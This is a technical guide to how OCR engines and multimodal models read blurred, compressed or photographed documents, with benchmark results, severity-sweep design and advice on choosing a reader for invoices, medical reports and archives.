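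Fields in one photograph can fail together because they share the same blur or glare. A test of ten fields on each of 60 invoices therefore doesn't give 600 independent readings, and it is safest to base the sample size on the number of invoices.

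## Testing models with controlled image damage

Photographs usually combine several kinds of damage, whereas a controlled test isolates one. Software applies a single change, such as blur, to a clean image at several strengths. The text and layout stay the same, so any errors beyond normal variation between runs must come from that change. The test also shows how fast reading gets worse as the damage increases and at what strength it fails.

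### How OCR-Robust chose its damage

*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) introduces a test of this kind called OCR-Robust. It has 812 images, each with a question that requires reading and often some reasoning. Of these, 482 show documents, receipts, screenshots, handwriting, signs and written maths problems, and 330 show charts, tables and geometry diagrams.

They first tried 18 kinds of damage on six models, using 100 questions from another test. They matched the strength of the different kinds using LPIPS, a computed estimate of how different two images look to a person. The table shows what share of its accuracy on clean images a model lost on average.

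| Damage | Loss |
|---|---|
| Pixelation | 46% |
| Glass blur (pixels displaced at random, as if seen through textured glass) | 45% |
| Elastic distortion (the image bends smoothly) | 31% |
| Motion blur | 29% |
| Defocus blur | 27% |
| Zoom blur | 24% |
| Colour shift (the red, green and blue layers move apart) | 23% |
| Snow | 22% |
| Slight rotation | 14% |
| Three kinds of noise | 9–14% |
| Glare | 12% |
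| Darkening | 6% |
| Moiré | 5% |
| Lower contrast, fog | 4% each |
| Frost | 2% |

This order depends partly on how the strengths were matched. Fog changes the look of the whole image but leaves the edges of the letters in place, so it can reach a given LPIPS value without making the text much harder to read. Glare looks fairly mild here, but on a real photograph it can erase a number completely.

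Cheng and colleagues dropped pixelation because, even at moderate strength, it made characters unrecognisable and the questions unanswerable. This is a loss for people who work with documents, because pixelation is the closest of the 18 kinds of damage to the shrinking that many images go through. Differences between the six models were also clearer with pixelation than with any other kind except motion blur.

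The researchers chose glass blur, motion blur, elastic distortion, colour shift and snow from the remaining types of damage. They wanted each type to do real harm, affect models differently and become steadily more harmful as its strength increased, and they wanted the set to cover several kinds of damage. When they redrew the 100 pilot questions at random 1,000 times, elastic distortion made the final five in 98% of cases but colour shift in only 44%, so a different sample could easily have produced a different set.

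### Average and worst-case retention

With three strengths for each kind of damage, there are 15 conditions. If A₀ is a model's accuracy on clean images and Aᵢ its accuracy in condition i, both from 0 to 1, the scores are

average retention R = (1/15) × Σᵢ min(Aᵢ/A₀, 1)

worst-case retention W = (lowest Aᵢ) / A₀

combined index = ∛(A₀ × R × W)

The index multiplies the three values, so a low score on any one pulls it down. It has to include clean accuracy because a system that reads text poorly can still have excellent retention. On charts, tables and diagrams, the system in which the document model PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 passed its text to GPT-5.1 had the highest average retention of all 18 systems, 0.98, but it answered only 26% of the questions correctly on clean images.

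Two models show why the worst case matters. These are their results on the 330 charts, tables and diagrams, with the damaged accuracies worked out from the retention scores:

| | Clean accuracy | Average under damage | Worst condition | R | W | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2% | about 70% | about 49% | 0.892 | 0.624 | 0.758 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 71.5% | about 70% | about 61.5% | 0.980 | 0.860 | 0.845 |

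Qwen leads on clean images, with 258 correct answers to Gemini's 236. The two are level on average, and Gemini leads by about 13 points in the worst case, with 203 correct answers to Qwen's 161.

Picking the lowest of 15 results exaggerates the damage somewhat, because an unlucky result is more likely to be the lowest. This effect is too small to explain the gap. Even if Gemini's worst-case retention were 0.79, the bottom of its 95% confidence interval, it would answer about 57% correctly.

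### Charts, model size and step-by-step prompting

Image damage reduced performance more on charts, tables and diagrams than on documents and signs. Worst-case retention averaged 0.68 for charts, tables and diagrams, compared with 0.83 for the other images. Colour shift was one of the main causes, and at its strongest setting several models lost over 40% of their clean accuracy.

Colour shift moves each colour layer by three to five pixels, so a thin black line can split into separate coloured lines. On a chart, this could make it hard to match a line to its legend entry. Image size may also matter, because Cheng and colleagues used the same pixel settings for every image, and a five-pixel shift does far more harm to a small chart than to a large scan.

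Larger models did not always keep more of their accuracy when images were damaged. In the InternVL3.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter model had better worst-case retention than the 38-billion-parameter model on both sets, for example 0.74 against 0.65 on charts, tables and diagrams. But the larger model started from a higher accuracy, so in their worst conditions the two answered almost the same share of those questions correctly, about 41% and 40%. On documents and signs, the larger model was still more accurate in the worst conditions, at about 50% against 47%.

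The standard prompt told models to give only the answer. When Cheng and colleagues instead asked three open models to reason step by step, clean accuracy rose on both sets. They conclude that this doesn't reliably help in the worst case, but their results on charts, tables and diagrams are more encouraging if one looks at accuracy as well as retention:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst-case retention | Worst-case accuracy |
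|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49% → 76% | 0.63 → 0.59 | 31% → 45% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 50% → 71% | 0.56 → 0.62 | 28% → 44% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57% → 62% | 0.63 → 0.65 | 36% → 40% |

Step-by-step prompting did not prevent the large drops in accuracy, and Qwen3-VL-8B lost a larger share of its accuracy on clean images than it did without the prompting. But all three models gave more correct answers in their worst condition with it than without it, probably because they reasoned better about text they could already read.

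### Two kinds of damage at once

Real images often have several faults, so Cheng and colleagues also tested GPT-5.1 on documents and signs with two kinds of damage at once, both at medium strength. They divided the loss from each pair by the sum of the two separate losses. A ratio above 1 means the pair does more harm than the two kinds of damage would if their separate effects were added together.

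Pixelation with snow had the highest ratio, 1.91, and lowered accuracy by 12.7 points, from 61.6% to 49.0%. Based on the published ratios, snow alone lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points and pixelation alone by about 2.7, for a total of 6.6. One possible reason for the larger combined drop is that a partly covered letter is still readable if its visible strokes are sharp, but not if pixelation has coarsened them.

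This is weak evidence for a general rule. Most other pairs did about as much harm as their separate effects added together, and some did less. The extra six points amount to about 29 questions, in the most extreme of ten pairs, on one model. GPT-5.1's accuracy on undamaged images also differed by a point between this experiment and the main one.

The small loss from pixelation alone also casts doubt on the reason for dropping it. GPT-5.1 could still read most of the text under medium pixelation, so a milder version could have stayed in the test.

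### How far the results apply

Cheng and colleagues say that they don't aim to simulate real damage, and some effects, such as snow, rarely appear on invoices. OCR-Robust also scores answers, not transcriptions, so a wrong answer may come from an error in reasoning rather than reading. GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions without seeing the image. Damage can't affect such answers much, so they make retention look better than it would be for reading alone.

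In *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, simulated damage predicted the size of real losses poorly but ranked the types of reader correctly. On average, general models lost the least under both simulated damage and real capture, and systems that read in stages lost the most.

### The exam study

In an earlier experiment, Urbanski and Peters measured transcription as well as answers (*Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, 2025). They made 720 page images from SAT exams, the US university admission tests. To each page they applied blur, perspective distortion, and noise combined with darkening, at seven strengths each. With the undamaged pages, this gives 15,840 images.

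The tests covered Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 Vision and a LLaVA-OneVision model, all now old. The models coped with mild damage, but errors often rose suddenly at higher levels, and one measure of transcription quality dropped sharply near the sixth level. Noise and darkening did less harm than blur or distortion. At the strongest blur, LLaVA-OneVision's word error rate (WER) exceeded 100%, and both smaller models answered fewer questions correctly than random guessing would.

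Urbanski and Peters considered text with a blur radius of seven pixels at 300 dots per inch (dpi) practically illegible to people. Gemini still answered about as many exam questions correctly at that level as the smaller models did on sharp pages. It may have extracted more from the blurred text than a person could, but memory and guessing could also have helped, because the exams were public and most questions had four options.

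The researchers infer from nearly equal character and word error rates that the models misread whole words rather than single letters. That would fit a strong language prior, but skipped lines also produce nearly equal rates, because they raise both by about the same amount.

### What lossy compression does to reading

OCR-Robust provides no evidence about the effects of compression, because Cheng and colleagues saved every damaged image as a PNG, a lossless format. Other sources provide little evidence, especially for the JPEG quality settings that people normally use.

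The largest study, *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), tested nine open models with 11 compression methods, but only at extreme settings. It used JPEG qualities of 1, 3, 5 and 6 on a scale of 1 to 100, whereas ordinary photographs are usually well above 50. The table shows the average drop in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on OCRBench, a test of text reading scored out of 1,000, and on GQA, a test about everyday scenes scored out of 100. File sizes are for the OCRBench images.

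| Method | Bits per pixel | Loss on OCRBench | Loss on GQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.53–0.62 | 335 | 13.3 |
| ELIC (a neural network trained to compress) | 0.12–0.28 | 87 | 5.0 |
| RDEIC (an image generator redraws the picture) | 0.03–0.11 | 400 | 3.2 |

RDEIC did the least harm on questions about scenes but did more harm than JPEG on text, though its files were at most about a fifth the size of JPEG's. A generator can redraw a tree with different leaves without causing problems, but changing a letter's strokes can turn it into another letter. Text in a heavily compressed image may therefore be unreliable even when the image looks good.

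Part of the loss from compression comes from models' unfamiliarity with compressed images. When Zhang and colleagues trained the vision encoder of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on such images, the model regained about 53 points on OCRBench under JPEG compression. Training can't restore detail that the file no longer contains, so this gain shows that the model had been missing some text that was still recoverable. In the InternVL3 family, larger models did not consistently lose less from compression.

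The only results for ordinary JPEG qualities are indirect. *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) compares qualities 70, 80 and 90. The ranking of nine models hardly changed with JPEG quality on MME, a general test, but changed considerably on a test that uses markers drawn on the image to show what the question is about. Neither result gives an error rate for reading text.

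*Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tests font recognition at compression qualities 75 and 10. Compression lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score by up to 10.2 points, while mild compression raised GPT-5.2's score from 53.5% to 61.8%. A model may need finer detail to identify a font than to read a word, so these figures probably don't apply to transcription.

*When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes a test closer to office scans, in which clean PDFs were converted to greyscale JPEGs at 72 dpi with a diagonal stamp across them. At that resolution, a lower-case x in 10-point type is only about 5 pixels high. When Tesseract read the pages, the score for answers fell from 0.825 to 0.244. When a multimodal model transcribed them, a joint score for answers and evidence fell only from 0.825 to 0.756.

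The experiment can't separate the effects of JPEG compression, low resolution and the stamp. The multimodal model also had help from context, since it could restore prefixes like "b06:" that followed a convention, while Tesseract turned that printed prefix into strings like "0%:". On the real scans that the experiment imitated, some identifiers followed no convention, and the model could not restore them.

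In *Artic*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a data-rate threshold for video. They compressed videos with H.265 to different data rates and asked the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.6V-Flash questions about them. About 82% of the questions involved text. Accuracy was 39% at 290 kilobits per second and reached 90% only above about 3,170. In a check of 100 questions, 93% of the reference answers were correct, so 90% is close to the highest possible score.

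These questions are much more sensitive to compression than average, because Wu and colleagues kept only those that another model answered correctly on the original video and wrongly at 200 kilobits per second. Only 8% of questions in an existing video test met that condition. They also found that accuracy reached 90% at about 908 kilobits per second when more of the data went to the part of the picture that mattered.

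None of these studies tested WebP, a common web image format, so a company that needs to know how far it can compress its invoices as WebP has to run its own tests.

### Designing a severity sweep

A severity sweep tests a model on the same documents while increasing the strength of one kind of damage. It needs clean originals with checked text, and the damage should match what occurs in the company's files. For most offices, shrinking, blur and JPEG compression are better starting points than simulated snow.

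Strengths should be relative to the size of the letters. If the exam pages used 10-point type, their lower-case letters were about 21 pixels high, so the strongest blur had a radius of a third of that. On small print in a reduced page, the same seven pixels would be more than the whole height of a letter. A reasonable first set of levels is:

| Damage | Measure | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Height of a lower-case x, in pixels | 20, 14, 10, 8, 6, 4 |
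| Blur | Radius as a share of that height | 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% |
| JPEG | Quality setting | 95, 85, 75, 50, 30, 15 |

If accuracy drops sharply between two levels of damage, the next run should add levels between them. The sweep should continue until the model fails, because otherwise the results can't show how much damage the model can handle.

Tests should apply damage in the order it happens to real files. A phone blurs the image first, then an app may compress it, and the provider's software may shrink it after upload. Shrinking also weakens earlier damage. A 3-pixel blur on a 300-dpi page becomes about 1 pixel wide when the page shrinks to 109 dpi. For JPEG, it also helps to move the page by a few pixels and compress it again, so that the block grid falls differently on the letters.

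Because every level uses the same documents, the useful figures are the fields that change. If b fields become wrong, c become right and n is the total, the rise in the error rate and its approximate 95% margin are

rise = (b − c)/n

margin = 1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

Suppose a model reads 600 invoice totals, one per invoice. At JPEG quality 30, it gets 14 totals wrong that it read correctly on the clean images, and gets 4 right that it had misread. The error rate rises by 1.7 percentage points, plus or minus 1.4. Running the clean images twice shows how many answers change without any damage.

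The company should decide in advance how large a rise in the error rate it will accept. If the limit is 1 percentage point, a cautious rule is to accept a quality setting only when the rise plus its margin of error is below 1 point. In a test of 600 totals, a setting that caused 3 new errors and corrected 1 old one would just pass.

When models transcribe full text, a few runaway outputs can distort the average error rates in a sweep. In *Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* (2026), a test on the script used for Hindi, blur raised DeepSeek-OCR's mean character error rate (CER) per sample to 74%, although the median was only 1.5% and only 2% of samples had a CER above 50%. The paper recommends reporting the median and the share of samples above 50% alongside the mean.

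Testers can leave combinations until the single sweeps are finished, since five kinds of damage make ten pairs. Shrinking followed by JPEG compression is a sensible first pair because many files go through both.

A sweep also needs repeating when the model changes. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) reports that OvisOCR3 loses 7.8 points between clean pages and real recaptures, while OvisOCR2, released in July 2026, loses 15.0. A compression limit measured on the older model could therefore be too strict for the newer one. If an update instead made a model more sensitive to image damage, the old limit would be unsafe.

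## Choosing between OCR engines, document models and general models

The choice of system depends on the kinds of errors it makes as well as how many. On poor images, OCR engines tend to garble or miss text. Multimodal models usually recover more, but they may also add text that isn't in the image, repeat text endlessly or switch to another script.

### Phone photographs of medical reports

Hospital staff in India often photograph printed ultrasound reports with their phones. In *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2026) tested eight text-reading systems on 60 of these photographs, which they picked at random from a set of 340 and transcribed by hand. They ran every system on their own computers because privacy rules often prevent hospitals from sending patient records to a cloud service.

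| Reader | Type | CER | WER | Numbers copied exactly | Seconds per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 3.1% | 7.8% | 95.0% | 55 |
| Phi-4 multimodal | General | 3.5% | 7.5% | 94.4% | 67 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 4.0% | 9.6% | 92.7% | 11 |
| GOT-OCR 2.0 | Document | 10.1% | 39.5% | 83.2% | 5 |
| docTR | OCR engine | 10.8% | 17.3% | 88.4% | 0.8 |
| PaddleOCR | OCR engine | 11.1% | 18.3% | 67.4% | 14 |
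| Surya | Document | 13.5% | 22.0% | 82.1% | 1.7 |
| Tesseract | OCR engine | 18.9% | 27.6% | 75.6% | 0.6 |

The general models made fewer than half as many character errors as any other system. They also copied the most numbers correctly, although docTR's results were not significantly different from those of InternVL and Phi-4. Even Qwen misread or missed one number in 20. The study doesn't report how many of the wrong numbers looked plausible.

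The comparison is somewhat unfair to the engines. The photographs averaged 968×1,237 pixels, or about 110 dpi if an A4 sheet fills the frame. A lower-case x in 10-point type would then be about 8 pixels high, below the 10-pixel minimum in Tesseract's old FAQ. Neveditsin and colleagues also used PaddleOCR's small "mobile" recogniser and an old version of Tesseract. Enlarging the images and choosing better settings might have closed part of the gap.

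Tesseract made more errors on blurred or shadowed pages, docTR on rotated pages, and Surya on pages where print showed through from the back. The general models' errors had little connection with any of these problems. However, these models sometimes copied text from another document visible behind the report, which in a hospital could put one patient's results in another's record.

The extra accuracy requires much more computation. At the measured speeds, docTR would read 1,000 pages in about 14 minutes and Qwen in 15 hours. Qwen and InternVL each needed 17 to 18 GiB of graphics memory, which fits on a 20 GB card.

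### Ancient Greek and Arabic books

The results are quite different when an engine has been trained on material like the test pages. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared five open multimodal models with Tesseract and Kraken on 90 pages of Ancient Greek editions and about 3,200 lines from Arabic books. Kraken is a recogniser that people can train on their own collections, and the Kraken models in this test had been trained on the collections that supplied the pages.

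| Reader | Type | Median CER, Greek | Greek lines with no errors | Median CER, Arabic | Arabic lines with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | OCR engine, trained on the collection | 4.1% | 53.4% | 3.1% | 22.2% |
| LightOnOCR-1B | Document | 4.1% | 27.3% | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 5.1% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| olmOCR-2 | Document | 6.4% | 11.8% | 10.5% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Document | 6.7% | 14.5% | 20.8% | 3.7% |
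| Tesseract | OCR engine | 7.5% | 21.2% | 24.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 8.0% | 6.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |

In Greek, Kraken and LightOnOCR had the same median CER, but Kraken read almost twice as many lines perfectly, so an editor would not need to correct half the lines in its text. Kraken had an advantage in this test because the researchers gave it the correct position of each line, while the multimodal models got whole pages reduced to about one megapixel. In Arabic, every system received the same images of single lines, and Kraken's CER was still less than a third of the next best.

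The multimodal models' errors were also harder to notice. When the models changed the letters of an Arabic word, the result was another real word 44.5% of the time, compared with 21.9% for Kraken. In Greek, the figures were 27.2% and 17.1%.

Only the multimodal models got stuck repeating a word, added formatting code or wrote Latin letters in Arabic lines. These failures were rare but sometimes extreme. On the 49 Arabic lines where LightOnOCR repeated itself, its character error rate averaged 6,894%.

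Forbidding models to write tokens from other scripts was an unreliable remedy for script switching. In Arabic, it made little difference to four models but raised DeepSeek-OCR's median CER by 79 points. In Greek, it raised all five models' CER by 12 to 75 points. One likely reason is that few tokens in these models' vocabularies are purely Greek, so the ban removed many of the tokens they normally use. Two methods that give the image more weight during decoding were also unreliable. Each helped the Qwen models in one language but either harmed them or made no clear difference in the other.

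### Whether an error depended on the image

To measure how much each error depended on the image, Karamolegkou and colleagues calculated every token's image gain:

gain = log P(token | image, prompt, text so far) − log P(token | prompt, text so far)

The model first transcribes the page. The researchers then feed it the same transcription with and without the image and compare the probabilities it gives each token. The gain is the token's log probability with the image minus its log probability without it. A gain of 0 means the image made no difference to the token's probability. With natural logarithms, a gain of 1.4 means the image made the token about four times as likely.

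These are the median gains on the Greek pages:

| Token in the transcription | olmOCR-2 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Right letter with a wrong accent or similar mark | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Part of a different Greek word | 0.17 | 1.97 |
| Latin lookalike of a Greek letter | 5.67 | 5.14 |

When olmOCR-2 wrote a different word, the image made the token only about 1.2 times as likely, so the model might well have written it without the image. For Qwen, the image made such tokens about seven times as likely, which suggests that Qwen misread the shapes. The Latin letters depended most on the image, as one would expect if the models confused letters that look alike.

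The test is more useful for explaining errors than for finding them, because correct tokens also have low gains. A low gain also doesn't prove that the model ignored the image for the whole word. Once a model has written the first half of a wrong word, the second half may follow from the spelling alone. Qwen's Greek result doesn't carry over to Arabic, where wrong words had lower median gains than accent errors in all three models tested.

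### Devanagari

*Can OCR-VLMs Read Devanagari?* compares ten systems on Devanagari, the script used for Hindi and Sanskrit. They read 100 clean, computer-generated images of Hindi sentences and 300 scans of words and short phrases from old Sanskrit books. Their output is scored from 0 to 100 with chrF++, which measures how many short sequences of characters and words it shares with the correct text.

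| Reader | Type | Clean sentences | Real scans | Scans with CER above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 96.5 | 86.3 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 98.0 | 82.2 | 0.7% |
| Mistral OCR | Document | 97.6 | 77.6 | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 95.9 | 75.2 | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 96.5 | 58.5 | 7.7% |
| EasyOCR | OCR engine | 93.6 | 58.3 | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | General | 93.3 | 45.4 | 14.7% |
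| olmOCR | Document | 93.4 | 40.5 | 12.0% |
| Unlimited-OCR | Document | 91.0 | 24.7 | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Document | 93.8 | 10.4 | 89.0% |

General models mostly did better than document models on the real scans, with Mistral OCR as the main exception. The difference was not visible on the clean sentences, where all ten systems scored above 90.

However, the scans show single words and phrases, while most document models are trained on whole pages. DeepSeek-OCR's 93.8 on clean sentences shows that it can read the script, so its sharp drop on the scans may come partly from the tiny images, the old type or the change from Hindi to Sanskrit. The result is a good reason to avoid these document models for cropped words, but it isn't a fair test of how well they read a full page of Hindi.

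Whether a model gets stuck repeating text depends partly on the software around it. On blurred sentences, DeepSeek-OCR's longest output was nearly 72 times the length of the true text. Output from Unlimited-OCR, which blocks repeated sequences, was never more than four times the true length.

EasyOCR, the OCR engine, made 197 character errors on the clean sentences, and 69 of them involved Devanagari numerals, which it misread or wrote as Latin digits. Three multimodal models made between three and seven such errors. Replacing a Devanagari 4 with a Latin 4 keeps the value, but an exact match would still fail.

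### Passing OCR text to a language model

In a two-stage system, an OCR engine or document model transcribes the page, and a language model then answers questions or extracts fields from the text. Because the transcription is a separate record, a clerk who finds a wrong total can check whether the error was already in the transcription or the language model picked the wrong number.

The transcription may lose the layout, though. If an invoice has columns for items, quantities and prices, an engine that reads down the columns might return "Bolts Nuts Washers 40 25 60 €12.00 €7.50". A price is missing, and the text doesn't show which item lacks one.

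*Evaluating Structured Information Extraction with Open Models* (2026) reports much better results from OCR engines that keep rows and tables intact than from engines that return disconnected blocks. Multimodal models that worked directly from the image generally did better than both.

Benkirane, Goldwater and colleagues (2026), in *DISCO*, compared the two approaches on three kinds of documents. The table shows how often the correct answer appeared somewhere in the reply:

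| Documents | OCR text to language model | Multimodal model transcribes, then answers from the text | Multimodal model answers from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pages | 84.1% | 85.1% | 88.0% |
| Infographics | 73.5% | 63.7% | 77.8% |
| Multi-page documents | 51.7% | 48.8% | 49.8% |

On infographics, making the multimodal model transcribe first lowered its score by 14 points because the layout was lost. On multi-page documents, OCR text led by only about two points on fewer than 500 samples, which could easily be chance. In addition, one of the two "OCR" systems was Mistral OCR, a document model.

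*A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) provides stronger evidence for splitting up long documents. Giving a multimodal model the whole PDF produced the lowest accuracy with every combination of models tested, and a multistage system produced the highest.

A two-stage system also passes every recognition error on to its second stage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* describes a competition system that answered about 85% of numerical questions correctly on clean PDFs. The competition's real test used low-resolution scans with watermarks. On those, the system answered 2.5% correctly with Tesseract as the reader and 17.6% with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the reader and the rest unchanged. The winning team scored 85% on a stricter measure, so the scans were readable.

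A language model may repair garbled text, but it does so without access to the page image. If the transcription has "1,4B0.00", the model may change the B to an 8. That is a sensible guess, but it removes the sign of an error, so the system should keep the original transcription.

Correcting transcriptions without the image has mixed results. When Karamolegkou and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B do this, it significantly improved the Greek text from four of seven readers but worsened the Arabic text from six of seven, and it raised Kraken's very low Arabic CER by 4.5 points. In the Devanagari study, a small model trained on EasyOCR's errors lowered EasyOCR's CER from 2.8% to 2.6% on clean images but raised it from 3.1% to 4.5% on low-resolution images. It also raised the CER of all three other readers tested, which made different errors.

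### Where newer models have narrowed the gap

With older models, separate OCR text could make a large difference. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, gave models business documents as images, as OCR text or as both. The scores are averages of F1 on supply-chain and finance documents:

| Model | Image only | OCR text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.1 | 70.1 | 71.5 |
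| Pixtral Large | 63.1 | 73.3 | 70.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.6 | 72.1 | 72.2 |

OCR text added 20 points for Claude 3 Opus but made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Recognition errors were more common with images alone, while OCR text led to more confusion about which value belonged in which field. The OCR engine was SAP's own, built to read business documents and preserve spacing, so a weaker engine would probably help less.

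Rewriting no longer separates the types cleanly either, since Gemini-3-Flash restored no more scrambled words than the OCR engines did.

The best general models now do very well on some tasks involving historical records. RISE, a humanities benchmark from the University of Basel, includes a test on 20th-century tables with typed and handwritten text in three languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.5 on it and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 95.1. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 92.0 in one run and 25.4 in another, which suggests that a change in settings or a failed run can affect the score more than the choice of model does.

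Newer models don't always score higher. In the RISE ranking across 13 tests, Gemini 3 Flash scores 76.3 and the newer Gemini 4 Argon scores 73.7. Qwen3.8-Flash, which runs on the university's own computers, scores 75.8 overall but only 65.3 on the test with 20th-century tables, so an archive that needs a local model should check results for its own type of record.

### A decision table

The last column lists the OCR engine or model to test first. These suggestions are based on the studies above and on judgement, and an organisation should trust a trial on its own documents over them.

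| Documents | Tolerance for invented text | Script | Can pages go to a cloud service? | Computing budget | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean typed letters and forms | Low | Latin | No | Low | OCR engine |
| Phone photographs of invoices | Low | Latin | Yes | Medium | General model, with an engine's text kept beside it |
| Phone photographs of medical reports | Very low | Latin | No | Medium | Small general model on a local graphics card, with people checking the numbers |
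| Many old books in similar type | Low | Any, if transcribed pages exist | No | Low after training | Recogniser trained on the collection |
| Mixed scans with no trained recogniser | Medium | Devanagari, for example | Yes | Medium | Several general models, compared on real scans |
| Large collection of printed pages, for search only | High | Latin | Either | Low | Document model with a limit on output length |
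| Faded records about named people | Very low | Latin | No | High | Engine and local general model, with people checking any name before use |

### Typed invoices

Suppose a company receives 5,000 invoices a month: 3,500 PDFs created directly by accounting software, 1,200 office scans and 300 phone photographs. The PDFs already contain exact text, so software can extract it without recognition. The company only needs to check that the text didn't come from an earlier OCR run.

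For the other 1,500 invoices, a general model working from the image is a good starting point, because most are short and their layout links each price to its item. Shen and colleagues estimated that models from 2024 and 2025 cost $0.001 to $0.05 a page, so reading 1,500 one-page invoices a month would cost $1.50 to $75. If an undetected wrong amount takes an hour to sort out, avoiding a few of these errors a month would justify the more expensive model.

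The company should also run an engine such as docTR, which would take about 20 minutes a month at the speed reported in the ultrasound study. On clean scans, the engine may be more reliable for invoice numbers because engines rarely rewrite unusual strings. On phone photographs, the general model probably reads the numbers more accurately. The company can test both assumptions on a few hundred invoices, then choose between the engine and the model for each field and image type.

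### Faded archive pages

Suppose an archive has 40,000 faded typewritten pages about named people and can't send them to a cloud service. Using only an OCR engine would make the pages hard to search, since docTR misread about five times as many words on a typical page of the Uruguayan archive as the best local general model. But the general models tested on that archive sometimes invented names.

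The archive could therefore store both transcriptions and search them together. If a name appeared only in the general model's text, a historian would have to find it in the image before citing it. At the speeds in the ultrasound study, one powerful graphics card would take about 9 hours to process the whole collection with docTR, about 5 days with InternVL and about 25 days with Qwen2.5-VL.

The trial should include covers, blank backs and pages with only a stamp. The *BHL OCR Leaderboard* from FineBooks, a project by Hugging Face and EleutherAI, scores nearly empty pages of old books separately, because models that read full pages well may invent a lot of text on nearly empty ones. In the competition with watermarked scans, the Qwen reader got stuck in loops on 35 nearly empty pages. To limit such loops, if a typical page has 2,000 characters, the archive could stop the model at 6,000 and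 send the page to a person.

If most pages come from a few typewriters, it may also be worth transcribing some of them to train a recogniser such as Kraken. The Greek and Arabic results suggest that a recogniser trained this way could beat a much larger general model, but those results came from printed books, so the archive should test a small batch before paying for more transcription.

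## Retaking, restoring and enlarging an image before reading it

When a model can't read the total on a photographed invoice, the image can be improved in several ways. Some add information the current image lacks, while others only rearrange its existing pixels. It is safest to start with methods that add information, then try those that rearrange pixels, and leave until last any method that may draw strokes that were never on the paper.

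| Order | Remedy | Adds information? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get the original file | Yes | It may no longer exist |
| 2 | Retake the photograph | Yes | The new one may be no better |
| 3 | Crop the field from a larger file | Yes, if the model received a reduced copy | The crop may cut off a label |
| 4 | Straighten the page and adjust the contrast | No | Faint strokes may disappear |
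| 5 | Restore or enlarge with a neural network | No | Clean but wrong characters |

### Originals and retakes

An email is often enough to get the original. A supplier can send the PDF that its accounting software produced, and someone who sent a photograph through a chat app, which may have compressed it, can resend it as a file.

When a document exists only on paper, moving the camera closer usually helps most. *Hawkeye* tested models on videos of packaging, books and other objects, filmed by people walking backwards so that the median text height shrank from 28 pixels to about 11. Models began to misread more once the text was smaller than about 20 pixels, though most stayed accurate down to about 5 pixels on clean, computer-generated letters. Blur, noise and video compression probably account for the difference, so letters that are tall enough to read in a screenshot may be far too small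 in a photograph.

A 12-megapixel phone photograph measures 3,000×4,000 pixels. Digits in 8-point type are about 27 pixels high if an A4 page fills the frame's height, and about 13 if it fills only half. The provider's software may then shrink the photograph further, so a second picture of the total alone helps.

### Cropping and rereading

Cropping recovers detail when the full-size file exists but the model received a reduced copy. Shrinking a 300-dpi page to fit the earlier Claude models' limits reduces its 8-point digits from 24 pixels high to 9. A crop of 1,500×700 pixels, enough for the totals at the bottom of the page, fits within those limits without shrinking, so the digits stay 24 pixels high.

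Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured this effect with random five-character codes on plain backgrounds of different sizes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read half of the codes when the capitals were 4.2 pixels high on a 1,024-pixel-wide image. On an 8,000-pixel-wide image, which the service shrinks, the capitals had to be 12 pixels high for the same accuracy. Taking a small crop from the large image should therefore let the model read letters about a third as tall equally well, although reading only half of the codes correctly is far too inaccurate for invoice numbers.

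They also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photograph in three ways: whole, as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles, and in a two-step zoom, where the model named the region it needed and received that region cropped from the original.

| Model | Whole photograph | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
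| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |

The zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles. The photographs showed everyday, satellite and surveillance scenes, so the gains on invoices could differ. In *CropVLM*, Carvalho, Dias and Martins (2025) trained a separate model to choose the crop, and they report improvements on high-resolution tasks without retraining the model that reads the crop.

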